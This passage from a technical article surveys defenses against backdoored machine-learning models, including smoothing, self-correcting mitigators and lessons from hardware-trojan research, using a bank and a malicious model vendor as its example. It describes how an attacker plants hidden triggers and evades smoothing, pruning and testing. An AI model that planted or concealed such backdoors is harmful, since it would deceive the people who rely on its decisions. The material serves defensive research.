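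Few defenses have proofs so far. Christiano has since returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes its main project as finding mechanistic explanations for what neural networks do. He hopes that a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation for its behavior, but he thinks the chance that this is feasible is below 50%.

### The open case of shallow circuits

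Christiano and colleagues single out as an open problem the family of polynomial-size circuits whose depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, grows only with the logarithm of *n*. This family lies between decision trees, which are easy to defend, and general circuits, which are not. Its circuits compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas, the kind in Read's example.

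Shallow circuits are not efficiently learnable if computing discrete cube roots, a standard number-theoretic problem, is hard. Since 2024, nobody appears to have settled whether they are efficiently defendable. If they are, they would be the first natural family known to be defendable but not learnable. If they are not, even quite simple programs could contain hidden exceptions.

The proof for general circuits doesn't carry over directly, because both of the attacker's programs would have to be shallow after obfuscation. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) gives a general way to build pseudorandom functions as shallow circuits (formally, NC^1) from any of several standard assumptions, but the attacker would also have to hide the exception within a shallow circuit. The earlier example of a random function with one listed exception was easy to defend against because the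 defender could read the list. A general defense would need a way to find the exception that works for every such shallow circuit.

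## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Relearning a function by vote gives the bank an answer unaffected by any backdoor, but it takes more computation than training a new model. If the bank knows something about the task, it can use methods that need less computation. These methods run the suspect model on inputs other than the one that just arrived and combine the answers, without trying to detect a backdoor.

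### Averaging over nearby inputs

Researchers developed randomized smoothing, the simplest of these methods, to defend against adversarial examples. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the results. Snoogle's key makes one small, precise change to the application, and the noise is meant to mask it.

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved what this achieves. Their theorem covers models that return a score between −1 and 1. A yes-or-no decision has to flip somewhere, so inputs close to the boundary would always be fragile. Write *f̃* for the model Snoogle delivered and *g* for the smoothed version. If an input consists of *n* numbers and the noise added to each follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then for any two inputs

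|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)| ≤ (*e*√2 / σ) · ‖*x* − *x′*‖,

where ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Nearby inputs therefore get similar scores, however maliciously Snoogle built *f̃*. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the model or the input. With 1,000 noisy copies, the bank gets within 0.1 of the true average almost 99% of the time.

Smoothing also distorts correct scores. If inputs are spread evenly over some region and the true score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the average error grows by at most 2*L*σ√*n*. The bank can check the effect by smoothing the model and measuring its accuracy on old loan records.

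The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, the true score changes by at most 1/1,000 per unit of distance, and the model has an average error of 0.1. With σ = 1, the noise moves a typical input by about 100 units, and the average error could rise to 0.3. At that noise level, the theorem limits a trigger's effect to 0.25 only if the trigger moves the input by less than about 0.065 units. The error of 0.3 is a worst-case bound, and earlier experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that smoothing harms real networks much less.

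The bank also has to know roughly how large the trigger is. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design a key that makes larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their signature backdoor could use an error-correcting code, so that the classifier can still read a signature partly damaged by noise. The bank could add more noise, but enough noise would make the model useless on ordinary applications too. They suggest that a defender look for other ways to detect changes that large.

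A different attack defeats smoothing even when the bank has chosen σ well. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on an entire neighborhood of inputs. Suppose Snoogle wants one favored customer to get a loan, so it builds a classifier that approves her application and all similar ones. Every noisy copy of her application is approved, so the average is an approval too. This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, which guarantees only that similar applications get similar scores, even if all those scores are wrong.

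Accuracy tests would not reveal the corrupted neighborhood, because it takes up almost no space. In 100 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another holds 1/2¹⁰⁰ of its volume, or about 1 part in 10³⁰. Snoogle could corrupt a region with a large radius around the customer's application without affecting any application the bank is likely to test.

### Asking random questions instead

Because Snoogle can corrupt everything near one application, the bank should ask about applications far away from it. This helps only if the decisions on those applications determine the decision on this one, which is true for some tasks but not usually. The 2024 paper builds on random self-reducibility, a technique from the 1980s that answers one particular question by combining the answers to random ones.

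Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a program *P* that adds and subtracts modulo *n*, meaning that results wrap around at *n* as hours do on a clock. The program is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user doesn't ask for *x* + *y* directly but picks a random number *u* and computes

*P*( *P*(*x*, +, *u*), +, *P*(*y*, −, *u*) ).

The *u* cancels out. For example, to add 412 and 305 modulo 1,000 with *u* = 700, the first call returns 112, the second returns 605, and the last adds these to get 717. If the program is right 85% of the time, all three calls succeed with probability 0.85³, or about 61%.

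One attempt is less reliable than running the program directly on 412 + 305. But repeating the direct query always gives the same answer, right or wrong, while each new *u* gives another chance of success. If the user repeats the calculation 101 times and takes the most common result, it is right about 99% of the time, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong. More repetitions improve this further, but there remains a small chance that the scattered errors happen to cluster. That chance vanishes as *n* grows.

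However, Snoogle would choose where to put its errors. It could make every sum that starts with 412 wrong, which affects only one addition in 1,000. The call *P*(412, +, *u*) would then fail for every *u*. To withstand an attacker, the defense has to make each query look like a random draw from the ordinary inputs, whatever input the attacker has picked. The model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, so each answer is probably correct.

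### What a clean answer has to match

Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. To prove a theorem about this kind of removal, Goldwasser and colleagues needed to define "clean" for a model that has no clean original.

Their definition uses a canonical model, a reference model that the defender specifies without looking at the suspect model. It could be the model an honest training algorithm would have produced, or a random choice among all sufficiently accurate models. A mitigator is a procedure that can query the suspect model and draw labeled examples from the real population. The mitigator is secure if, for every suspect model that is accurate enough, it outputs a model that is accurate and essentially the same as the canonical model. The canonical model depends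 only on the task, so Snoogle's choice of *f̃* can have almost no influence on the result. Differential privacy, a standard way to protect personal data, relies on similar reasoning. People can safely contribute their data if the published result would have been nearly the same without it.

A global mitigator returns a complete clean model, while a local one returns a clean answer for a single input. Definitions of "essentially the same" also vary. In the strongest version, the total variation distance between the mitigator's output and the canonical model is negligible, so no test could tell them apart. A weaker version for numerical scores requires that, on every input, the answer almost certainly falls within δ of the canonical score. Snoogle may still control where in that range it falls.

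The bank can limit this remaining control by rounding. Suppose the mitigator guarantees a credit score accurate to within one point. The bank adds a random offset between 0 and 20 and rounds down to a multiple of 20. Snoogle can then change the result at most about 5% of the time, but the score can be off by up to 21 points.

These guarantees hold under two conditions. First, the suspect model has to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the bank can check beforehand with a modest number of labeled applications. Second, the true labels have to follow a pattern that the mitigator can exploit, such as a score that is a weighted sum of the customer's details. The bank may be able to test for some patterns efficiently, but in general it has to assume that the labels follow one. This assumption concerns borrowers and repayment, which Snoogle doesn't control, so the bank doesn't have to assume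 that Snoogle is honest.

This setting reverses the roles in the defendability game of Christiano and colleagues. Nature chooses the distribution, and the attacker can pick any input after building the model, so the guarantee also covers triggers that contain a digital signature. However, a mitigator only has to give the canonical answer, not recover the answer of one particular original function.

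### Recovering a short list of patterns

The global mitigator in the 2024 paper works when an input consists of *n* yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and −1, and all combinations are equally likely. Any function *f* of such answers can be written as a weighted sum of parities:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *f̂*(*S*) · χ_*S*(*x*).

Here *S* runs over all subsets of the questions, χ_*S*(*x*) is the product of the answers to the questions in *S*, and *f̂*(*S*) is the weight of that product, called a Fourier coefficient. A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees have this property, with τ = 1/32 for trees that ask at most six questions.

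Suppose the true labels are close to a τ-heavy function *h*, and Snoogle's model is accurate too. More exactly, both *h* and *f̃* have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². The mitigator then works as follows:

1. It queries *f̃* with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the large weights of a function without computing all 2ⁿ of them. The list it returns includes every weight of at least 2τ/3 and none below τ/2.
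2. It throws away the sizes of those weights and keeps only the list of subsets.
3. It estimates each weight again from the bank's own labeled records, by averaging the product of the label and χ_*S*(*x*).

The accuracy condition keeps each weight of *f̃* within τ/3 of the same weight of *h*. A weight that is at least τ in *h* is therefore at least 2τ/3 in *f̃*, and one that is zero in *h* is at most τ/3 in *f̃*. So the algorithm returns exactly the list for *h*, whatever Snoogle did to the model. Since everything else comes from clean data, the result barely depends on *f̃*.

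This can greatly reduce computing time. For decision trees whose depth is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, the known method for learning from random examples takes time that grows like *n*^(log *n*), faster than any polynomial. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even functions that depend on only log *n* of the answers from random examples. The mitigator takes polynomial time because it can query Snoogle's model on inputs of its choice.

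The accuracy requirement is severe, though, because a yes-or-no classifier can have an error rate of at most (τ/12)². With 64 questions and trees of depth six, that is 1 in 147,456, or about seven wrong decisions per million. A loan classifier that is right 90% of the time falls far short of this, and so would the pattern behind real loan defaults.

This method probably needs such a strict limit. If the allowed error were as large as τ², Snoogle could choose one of the true function's weights, delete it completely, and still pass the accuracy test. The query step would then miss that weight. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that weakening the accuracy condition, if possible, would require new ideas.

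### Extrapolating along a line

The 2024 paper gives local mitigators for numerical scores. The basic one assumes that the true score is close to a linear function, such as a weighted sum of income, debt and other details plus a constant. It also assumes that the *n* details of an ordinary application are spread evenly over a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes.

The mitigator draws a random application *x*, follows the straight line from the application *x\** through *x* to the edge of the region, and picks a second point *x′* on that line. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so the scores at *x* and *x′* determine the score at *x\**. The addition trick, which would split *x\** into a random *u* and the remainder *x\** − *u* and add their scores, fails here because the remainder depends on *x\**, which the attacker chose, and may not be a possible application.

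Each of the two points has to look like an ordinary random application when considered alone. Choosing *x′* evenly along the line would put half of the choices in the half nearest *x\**, which in many dimensions contains almost none of the volume. If the line has length *t*, the mitigator therefore picks a point at distance *r* from *x\** with probability density

*n r*^(*n*−1) / *t*ⁿ.

This makes *x′* exactly as random as *x*. Snoogle can't corrupt most such points without failing the accuracy test, so the model's scores at *x* and *x′* are very likely good. If the points lie at distances *r* and *r′* from *x\**, the extrapolated score is

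( *r* · *f̃*(*x′*) − *r′* · *f̃*(*x*) ) / (*r* − *r′*).

The mitigator discards pairs that lie too close together, repeats the procedure with new lines, and returns the median, which a minority of corrupted answers can't move far. In the proof, 6,400 lines are enough to keep the chance of failure below one in 100 million. That takes at most 12,800 queries, regardless of how many details an application has. The bank needs no labeled examples beyond those for the accuracy test, whereas training a linear model from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to *n*.

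The drawback is that this method magnifies small errors in the model's scores. With 100 details per application, half of the random points lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way to the edge, so the mitigator has to extrapolate across the whole line from two points that are usually about 1% of its length apart. The theorem allows for errors to grow by a factor of 20*n*, where *n* is the number of details. To get a score within one point for 100 details, the bank needs a model that is within 1/2,000 of a point on 99% of ordinary applications, and the labels must fit a linear function just as closely.

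An improved version also stops Snoogle from pushing a customer's score systematically up or down. It assumes that the labels differ from a linear function only by random noise symmetric around zero. The bank compares *f̃* with labeled examples to estimate the bias Snoogle introduced, then subtracts it. Any customer's average score across repeated runs then equals the linear function's value, although Snoogle can still make the scores more variable.

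This version combines its estimates by splitting them into batches, taking the median of each batch and averaging the medians. The more common method averages each batch and takes the median of the averages, but it fails if most batches contain an extreme value. When a third of the estimates are bad, 5/9 of batches of two contain at least one bad estimate.

The improved version also reduces the growth in error from a factor proportional to *n* to one of about *n*^0.9, but by the theorem's formula, this requires *n*, the number of details per application, to exceed about 10⁵¹. The theorem shows that growth proportional to *n* isn't inevitable, but it doesn't improve accuracy at any realistic size.

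### Curved patterns and their cost

The same approach works for polynomials, which can include terms such as income squared or income multiplied by debt. Along any straight line, a polynomial of degree *d* becomes a one-variable polynomial that *d* + 1 points determine. The mitigator draws *d* + 1 points on a random line through *x\**, each of which looks like an ordinary application on its own. It then fits the curve, evaluates it at *x\**, and again takes the median over many lines.

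In the table, *s* is a security parameter, and the chance of failure becomes negligible as *s* grows. For the Fourier method, ε₀ is the mean squared error of the suspect model and ε₁ is the error the bank will accept in the clean model.

| Pattern in the true labels | Output | Queries to the suspect model | Labeled examples for the repair | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy | Clean model | Polynomial in *n*, 1/τ and *s* | Proportional to (*s* + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)) | From ε₀ to any chosen ε₁ above it |
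| Linear, basic version | One answer | At most 640*s* | None | Factor of 20*n* |
| Linear with harmless noise | One answer | 2*s* | *s* | From δ/*n* to δ(1/*n* + ln(*s*)/*s*^(1/4)) |
| Polynomial of degree *d* | One answer | *s*(*d* + 1) | None | Factor of 4(80*nd*²)^*d* |

The number of examples needed to learn a polynomial from scratch grows like a power of *n* with an exponent proportional to *d*, so the saving in data is large. But the error also grows, by a factor of about four billion for *n* = 100 and *d* = 2. Snoogle's model would have to be accurate to nine decimal places for the bank's score to be reliable to within a few points.

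Some of this growth is unavoidable if the bank wants the true polynomial's value. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two functions on the unit ball. One is zero everywhere, and the other, for *d* = 2, is 1 − ‖*x*‖², which falls from 1 at the center to 0 at the edge. When *n* is 10,000, nearly all of the ball's volume lies so close to the edge that the two functions differ by 0.01 or more on fewer than one point in 10²¹. A model that always returns zero is therefore an excellent approximation of both. A bank that can only query this model cannot tell whether the right answer at the center is 0 or 1.

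### Limits on mitigation in general

Each of these mitigators exploits a particular pattern. A theorem Feldman proved in 2009 implies that no method that works for all tasks and all populations can be faster than learning from scratch.

Suppose someone had such a method. A learner without any suspect model could collect a large sample of labeled applications and run the method as if that sample were the whole population. The learner would answer queries about applications in the sample by looking up their labels, and could make up answers to any other queries, since those applications never occur in this population. This would produce an accurate model in about the time the method takes, plus the time to collect the sample. For a family with VC dimension *d* and a target error ε, the sample size is about *d* log(*d*/ε)/ε².

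This is a problem for the bank even if Snoogle is honest. In that case *f̃* could be the true labeling function, and querying it would still not speed up learning in general. The 2024 mitigators avoid the problem because they work only for one known distribution of inputs. The learner's sample is a tiny part of that distribution, so the mitigators' guarantees don't apply to it.

Queries can make learning much easier when the distribution is fixed. An example is a parity function, whose output depends on whether an odd number of certain hidden input bits are 1. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn such a function from random examples if some of the labels are wrong. With queries, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the hidden bits efficiently.

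Even a fixed distribution doesn't help if the labels have no pattern. Suppose a coin flip determines the label of each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Knowing the labels of a million inputs then doesn't help predict the label of another. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in this case a mitigator with *k* labeled examples and *q* queries does no better than a learner with about 2(*k* + *q*) examples. Their argument covers defenders who can only query the model. The obfuscation result of Christiano and colleagues is a counterpart for defenders who can also read its code.

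Loan data also violates the assumption about inputs. The linear mitigator needs applications spread evenly over a known convex region, but income, age and requested amount are related in complicated ways. If the bank drew points evenly from all conceivable applications, many would describe people who don't exist, such as teenagers with 40 years of employment. The accuracy test doesn't measure how the classifier scores these applications, so Snoogle could set their scores freely, and the mitigator would let those scores affect decisions on real customers.

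These methods are even harder to apply to language tasks. To use self-correction on a request to summarize a contract, the bank would need a way to draw random, ordinary-looking documents whose summaries together determine the summary of this one. The 2024 paper doesn't suggest how to do that. Prompts also don't fill a convex region evenly, and nobody can write down their distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether broader families that are common in real data also allow this kind of removal. They also suggest that a defender might achieve more by reading the model's weights, which their mitigators never do.

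### When many answers are right

A prompt usually has more than one good answer, which changes how removal relates to detection. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared two kinds of defender who receive an input chosen by an attacker. A detecting defender must flag the input if the model's answer is wrong. A mitigating defender can also give its own answer, and must flag the input if that answer is wrong. Neither is allowed to flag many ordinary inputs. The trainer is honest in this setting, so the threat is adversarial inputs, including jailbreaks, not planted backdoors.

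Gluch and Goldwasser proved that for classification, where each input has one correct label, a defense by detection exists exactly when a defense by mitigation does. A defender that can detect can also mitigate by passing on the model's answer together with any flag, and one that can mitigate can also detect by comparing its own answer with the model's, as in the defendability game. This result doesn't conflict with the 2024 mitigators, which work against undetectable backdoors. Gluch and Goldwasser note that the equivalence may not hold when the trainer is malicious.

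The comparison doesn't work when there are many correct answers. Two good models will usually summarize a contract in different words, so a defender who flagged every difference would flag nearly every summary. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. If the model was trained on *K* examples, mitigation takes only about √*K* new ones. Detection fails even if the defender has far more data than the trainer and the attacker has only a fixed number of examples.

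In this task, every question has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to a question at level *k* is itself a question at level *k* + √*k* or above. Answering questions at level *k* takes a number of training examples proportional to *k*. The attacker asks the model an easy question, then feeds each answer back in as the next question. A model trained on a million examples reaches a question it can't answer within a few thousand rounds.

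Half of the ordinary questions in the task are encrypted, and the attacker encrypts its question too, so a detector can't see the level that would expose it. The mitigating defender doesn't need to know the level. The new examples let it answer questions at a slightly higher level than the model could, and fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, lets it do so without decrypting the question. The proof assumes that this encryption and two other cryptographic tools are secure.

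The task is artificial, and nothing suggests that summarizing contracts has the same structure. But it shows that the equivalence for classification can't extend to all generative tasks. So even if no detector can identify the dangerous prompts, a defender of a language model can't conclude that removal is hopeless.

A 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, measures resources in computing power instead of data. It proves that once the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's resources, every learnable classification task has either a defense or a single attack that fools every weaker defender with ordinary-looking inputs. A new generative task has neither when the gap is smaller. Every fixed model for that task can be attacked, but a defender who uses about the square root of the training compute after seeing the question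 can answer correctly.

The defense in the revised paper computes its answers separately instead of building on the trained model, so it is more like a replacement for the model than a repair. Whether any task forces a defender to reuse the trained model is an open question. Such tasks are the relevant case for a bank that wants to keep using the model it paid for.

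## What research on malicious circuits in chips adds

Companies that buy computer chips have a problem much like the bank's, and researchers were working on it several years before the first data-poisoning backdoors of 2017. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip that stays dormant until a rare condition activates it. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides a trojan into a trigger, which recognizes the condition, and a payload, which changes what the chip does, for example by leaking a secret key or shutting the chip down.

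Few buyers can avoid the risk by making their own chips. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate that a leading-edge factory would cost $15 billion to $20 billion by 2020, too much for most chip companies and even for nation states. Most designers therefore send their designs to an outside manufacturer, or foundry, and get back a chip that they can test but cannot practically look inside.

Tests rarely activate a competent attacker's trojan. *Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans* (Gałązka, 2024) describes two common kinds of trigger. A cheat code is a particular input that activates the trojan, like the trigger of a backdoor in a model. A time bomb activates the trojan after a set number of uses. A classifier with fixed weights can't contain this kind of time bomb because it stores no count of its uses.

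*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can patch a trojan out of a chip once a foundry has made it. Much of the research is therefore about how to use a suspect chip safely without finding the trojan, which is close to what the bank wants to do with Snoogle's classifier.

### A design to compare against

A chip starts as a written specification. Engineers turn this into code, then into a netlist (a list of logic gates and the connections between them), and finally into a geometric layout for the foundry. The rough correspondence with models is:

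| Chip | Model |
|---|---|
| Foundry | Trainer, such as Snoogle |
| Netlist | Weights |
| Functional testing | Evaluation on examples the trainer never saw |
| Cheat code | Trigger |

The second row is the weakest match. The chip buyer supplies the netlist that the foundry has to implement, but can't easily see whether the chip it receives matches. With a model, the bank can read every weight the seller supplies, but no intended version exists to compare them with.

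Having a design helps the chip buyer a great deal, but inspection is still difficult. An inspector can grind down a chip, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample, and it can also miss changes. Dorschel and colleagues studied chips from four generations of manufacturing technology and in each found components that looked the same in the pictures but computed different functions, mostly exact opposites. Designers can identify these lookalikes in advance and avoid using them.

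If the bank had the intended weights, it could compare them with Snoogle's file in seconds and find every difference, but it would then have no need for Snoogle's file.

With a trusted design, the buyer can also check a chip as it runs. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) adds circuits that separately predict some property of each output, such as whether certain groups of bits contain an odd number of 1s. If the output doesn't match the prediction, the circuits raise an alarm. The buyer sets the exact property after manufacture, so the foundry can't design a trojan around it. The method never raises a false alarm, but it requires a trusted description of what the chip should compute, and nobody has such a description for judging creditworthiness.

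### Disabling what the tests never use

Sometimes the attacker tampers with the design before it reaches the foundry. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, developed a defense called BlueChip for this case. It looks for circuitry that the designer's tests never exercise, because a trojan that was active during the tests might be detected. BlueChip replaces this circuitry with hardware that raises an exception. If a program later needs the missing circuit, the exception passes control to software, which computes the result instead. BlueChip stopped every attack that Hicks and colleagues tried and slowed the processor only slightly.

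A circuit that stays idle in tests may still have a legitimate purpose, such as handling a rare error. If BlueChip removes such a circuit by mistake, the computer can keep working because software does the circuit's job instead, following the processor's specification of what each instruction should do.

Pruning is the counterpart for neural networks. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and deletes the neurons that stay idle, hoping that the backdoor needs them. But there is no specification of what each neuron should do, so if a deleted neuron helped the classifier assess an unusual but honest customer, software cannot take over its function. The bank has to hope that further training repairs the damage.

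Pruning units that are inactive on clean inputs would disable some cryptographic backdoors but not others. In a simple version of the signature backdoor, much of the checking routine does arithmetic on every input, but the unit that signals a valid signature is inactive on clean ones. Pruning would delete that unit and disable the backdoor. In the Fourier-feature network, every hidden unit responds to ordinary applications, so there would be no inactive units to delete.

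*Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) describes a more sensitive tool that also flags nearly unused circuits. It found at least one suspicious wire in every test design with a backdoor, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of wires in most groups of designs. Stealthier designs still escaped this general kind of analysis. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier defenses against trojans were all either quickly circumvented or unrealistically expensive.

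These tools assume that a rare trigger must involve a rarely used component. The trigger must be rare as a whole, or ordinary use would set it off, but each component that helps recognize it can be in constant use. Thomas Read's formula, which defeated a similar check on individual gates, shows how this can happen. An idle component is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but finding none is weak evidence that a chip or a network is clean. The depth check for decision trees also relies on rarity, but it has a proof.

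### Keeping the trigger from arriving

In 2011, Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed leaving the trojan in place and scrambling the chip's inputs so that the trigger never arrives intact. This is simplest for a memory chip, which stores and returns data without computing on it. A small trusted circuit flips a random selection of bits in each word before storing it and flips them back when the word returns.

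Suppose the trojan activates on one particular 64-bit word. If an attacker sends that word, the memory chip receives a random one instead, which matches the trigger with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴. After a billion attempts, the chance that the trojan has received its trigger is about 1 in 18 billion. The buyer doesn't need to know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

Scrambling is harder for a chip that computes, because the buyer must be able to recover the right answer from the scrambled one. If a chip triples numbers, the trusted circuit can pick a random number *r*, send *x* + *r* instead of *x*, and subtract 3*r* from the result. This is the same trick as random self-reducibility. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018) note in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* that input scrambling originally worked only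 for specialized cryptographic functions.

Scrambling also doesn't stop a time bomb, which can ignore the data and count clock cycles. Waksman therefore combined scrambling with an analysis of the design beforehand and a monitor that looks for a trojan's effects at runtime, assuming that an attacker could get past any one of the three.

### Buying from several suppliers

A buyer could also order the same chip from three suppliers, give each chip the same input and take the majority answer. If only one supplier were malicious, the other two chips would still give the correct answer. This fails if the same attacker has altered all three chips in the same way, because they all give the same wrong answer.

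Mavroudis and colleagues built a system for cryptographic keys that needs only one honest chip. Each chip holds a share of the key, and nobody can reconstruct the key without all the shares. If each of *k* suppliers has an independent chance *p* of delivering a compromised chip, then

Pr[the key is safe] = 1 − *p*ᵏ.

If each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of providing a malicious chip, the key is safe with probability 99.9%. Majority voting on answers requires at least two non-malicious chips out of three, which lowers the probability to 97.2%. The prototype used 120 chips, and the protection added less than 1% to the computing time for decryption and signing.

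The weak points are the assumption that suppliers are independent and the value of *p*, which nobody has an accepted way to estimate. Bronchain and colleagues add that keeping a key secret doesn't guarantee that the system works, since a malicious chip can still fail to do its part.

### A random number of tests

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) shows how to get a numerical guarantee even if a single malicious foundry makes all the untrusted chips. The method works for any circuit and combines scrambling, voting and testing. It covers cheat codes, time bombs and any other trojan that communicates only through the chip's normal inputs and outputs, which excludes a trojan with a hidden radio. The trojan may be larger than the legitimate circuit, and the only limit on the foundry is that it can't break the cryptography.

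The finished device has one small trusted chip, called the master, and several groups of three untrusted chips. It handles each input as follows:

1. For each group, the master splits the input into shares that look random.
2. The three chips compute on their shares. They can exchange messages only through the master.
3. The master combines each group's shares into an answer.
4. The master outputs the answer that most groups gave.

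For example, to split the digit 7 into three shares, the master could pick 4 and 9 at random and then set the third share to 4, because 4 + 9 + 4 = 17, which ends in 7. Each share on its own is a random digit. The actual protocol is more elaborate because the chips also have to multiply shared numbers, but the data each chip receives still reveals nothing about the input.

An attacker therefore can't send a cheat code to any one chip. The chip's inputs also look equally random in testing and in real use, so a trojan can't use them to distinguish the two. But a trojan can still count runs. If the buyer always ran exactly a million tests, the foundry could set a time bomb for run 1,000,001.

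The buyer picks the number of tests at random, anywhere from 1 to *t*, and afterwards uses the chip at most *n* times. Suppose the chip gives its first wrong answer on run *k*. If the buyer is still testing, the test catches it. If the buyer has already finished using the chip, the wrong answer does no harm. The trojan succeeds only if the buyer stopped testing during the *n* runs just before run *k*. That covers at most *n* of the *t* possible stopping points, so the trojan's chance of success is at most *n*/*t*.

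If the buyer tests a chip a random number of times, up to a million, and then uses it 1,000 times, a time bomb has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping the tests and going off in use. The foundry can't improve its odds by setting the bomb to go off early. For example, a chip that misbehaves on its second run escapes the tests only if the buyer stopped after one.

Voting makes the chance much smaller. The buyer picks a separate random number of tests for each group, so the foundry can't arrange for the groups to fail together. With λ groups, at least half have to fail before the majority can be wrong, and Bronchain and colleagues give the bound

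Pr[any wrong output in *n* uses] ≤ (4*n*/*t*)^⌈λ/2⌉,

where ⌈λ/2⌉ is half the number of groups, rounded up. The factor of 4 allows for the many possible combinations of failing groups. With five groups, a million tests and 1,000 uses, the bound is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. Adding up the probabilities exactly gives about 1 in 100 million. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their first theorem in 2020, after Bronchain and colleagues had published this bound, so the precise conditions may differ slightly. Testing amplification, as they call the method, turns a modest guarantee from testing into a very strong one.

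Bronchain and colleagues built a prototype with one group of three chips and used it to estimate what a full device for AES, a standard encryption method, would require. With 13 groups and a week of testing, the device could encrypt one gigabit of data with at most a 2⁻⁸⁹ chance of a wrong output. The master would need the equivalent of 337 simple logic gates, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES circuit. A buyer can inspect or build something that small with much more confidence. But the device would contain 39 untrusted chips, and the guarantee would cover only that gigabit, or about eight million encryptions.

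Gałązka reports that Dziembowski and colleagues also proved that no protection is possible if an untrusted party makes the whole device, and that the trusted part, the master, has to do some nontrivial computation.

### Removing the limit on uses

Other methods allow unlimited use but have other drawbacks. In verifiable computation, for example, the untrusted chip attaches a short proof to each answer and the master checks it. Every answer that passes is correct, but a trojan can stop the device at any time by sending bad proofs.

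Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, use a much simpler device with 12 copies of the original circuit. The buyer tests each copy up to *T* times, then connects them to a master circuit that sends each input to a random selection of copies and stops if their answers differ. Copies that count their uses soon have different counts, which makes it hard for them to misbehave at the same time. They proved that the foundry will almost certainly be caught unless the share of outputs it corrupts is at most on the order of 1/*T*. They conjecture that two copies would be enough.

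No scheme this simple can do fundamentally better. Suppose the foundry builds all 12 copies to give the same wrong answer on a random one in 100 million inputs. Comparing the copies then reveals nothing, and if the buyer tests each copy a million times, there is about an 89% chance (*e*^(−0.12)) that all 12 million tests miss the bad inputs.

| Method | Work for the trusted part | Guarantee | Main restriction |
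|---|---|---|---|
| Testing amplification | Split inputs, combine answers, take a vote | All outputs are correct, except with tiny probability | Limited number of uses |
| Verifiable computation | Check a proof for each answer | Every accepted output is correct | A trojan can stop the device |
| Comparing copies | Choose copies and compare their answers | At most about 1/*T* of outputs are wrong, or the trojan gets caught | Inputs must be independent random draws, and the circuit must not change state |

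The last restriction would rule out comparing copies as a defense against Snoogle's profile-cleaning service. The guarantee applies to the share of wrong answers on random inputs, but a paying customer chooses the input and needs only one wrong answer.

Gałązka also considers a weaker attacker, who has to keep the circuit's layout of gates and connections and can only flip signals or fix them at 0 or 1. Against this attacker, designers can rebuild the circuit, at less than 20 times its original size, so that a small number of tests gives lasting protection. The result covers only attackers who modify a known design, whereas a trainer who builds the whole model has much more freedom.

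### Which ingredients models share

All the methods with guarantees need a source of correct answers, either to check the tests or to define a correct computation. Slow but trusted software can supply those answers for an encryption chip, but for a loan classifier the bank would need a clean classifier, which it doesn't have. If the bank used Snoogle's weights as the specification, testing amplification would guarantee that the chips ran Snoogle's classifier faithfully, including its backdoor. Verifiable computation has the same limitation, because it can prove that an output follows from the weights but not that the weights contain no backdoor.

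The trusted component is the easiest part to copy. The bank can write a short program on its own computer that changes applications before they reach the classifier, compares answers or takes a vote, but deciding what that program should do is difficult.

Independent suppliers would help, but less than they do with chips. Any disagreement between two chips exposes a fault, because correct chips agree on every input, but honest classifiers often disagree about borderline customers. Suppose the bank buys classifiers from Snoogle and two honest competitors and takes the majority decision. If the competitors disagree on 10% of applications, Snoogle's classifier decides those. Snoogle could still sell approvals to these customers, but not to anyone whom both competitors refuse.

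That would substantially restrict Snoogle's business, and the bank wouldn't have to find the trigger. But the vendors may not be independent. If all three adapted the same open model or trained on the same poisoned web pages, they could share a backdoor. The relearning vote avoids this problem because its independence comes from fresh samples instead of separate vendors.

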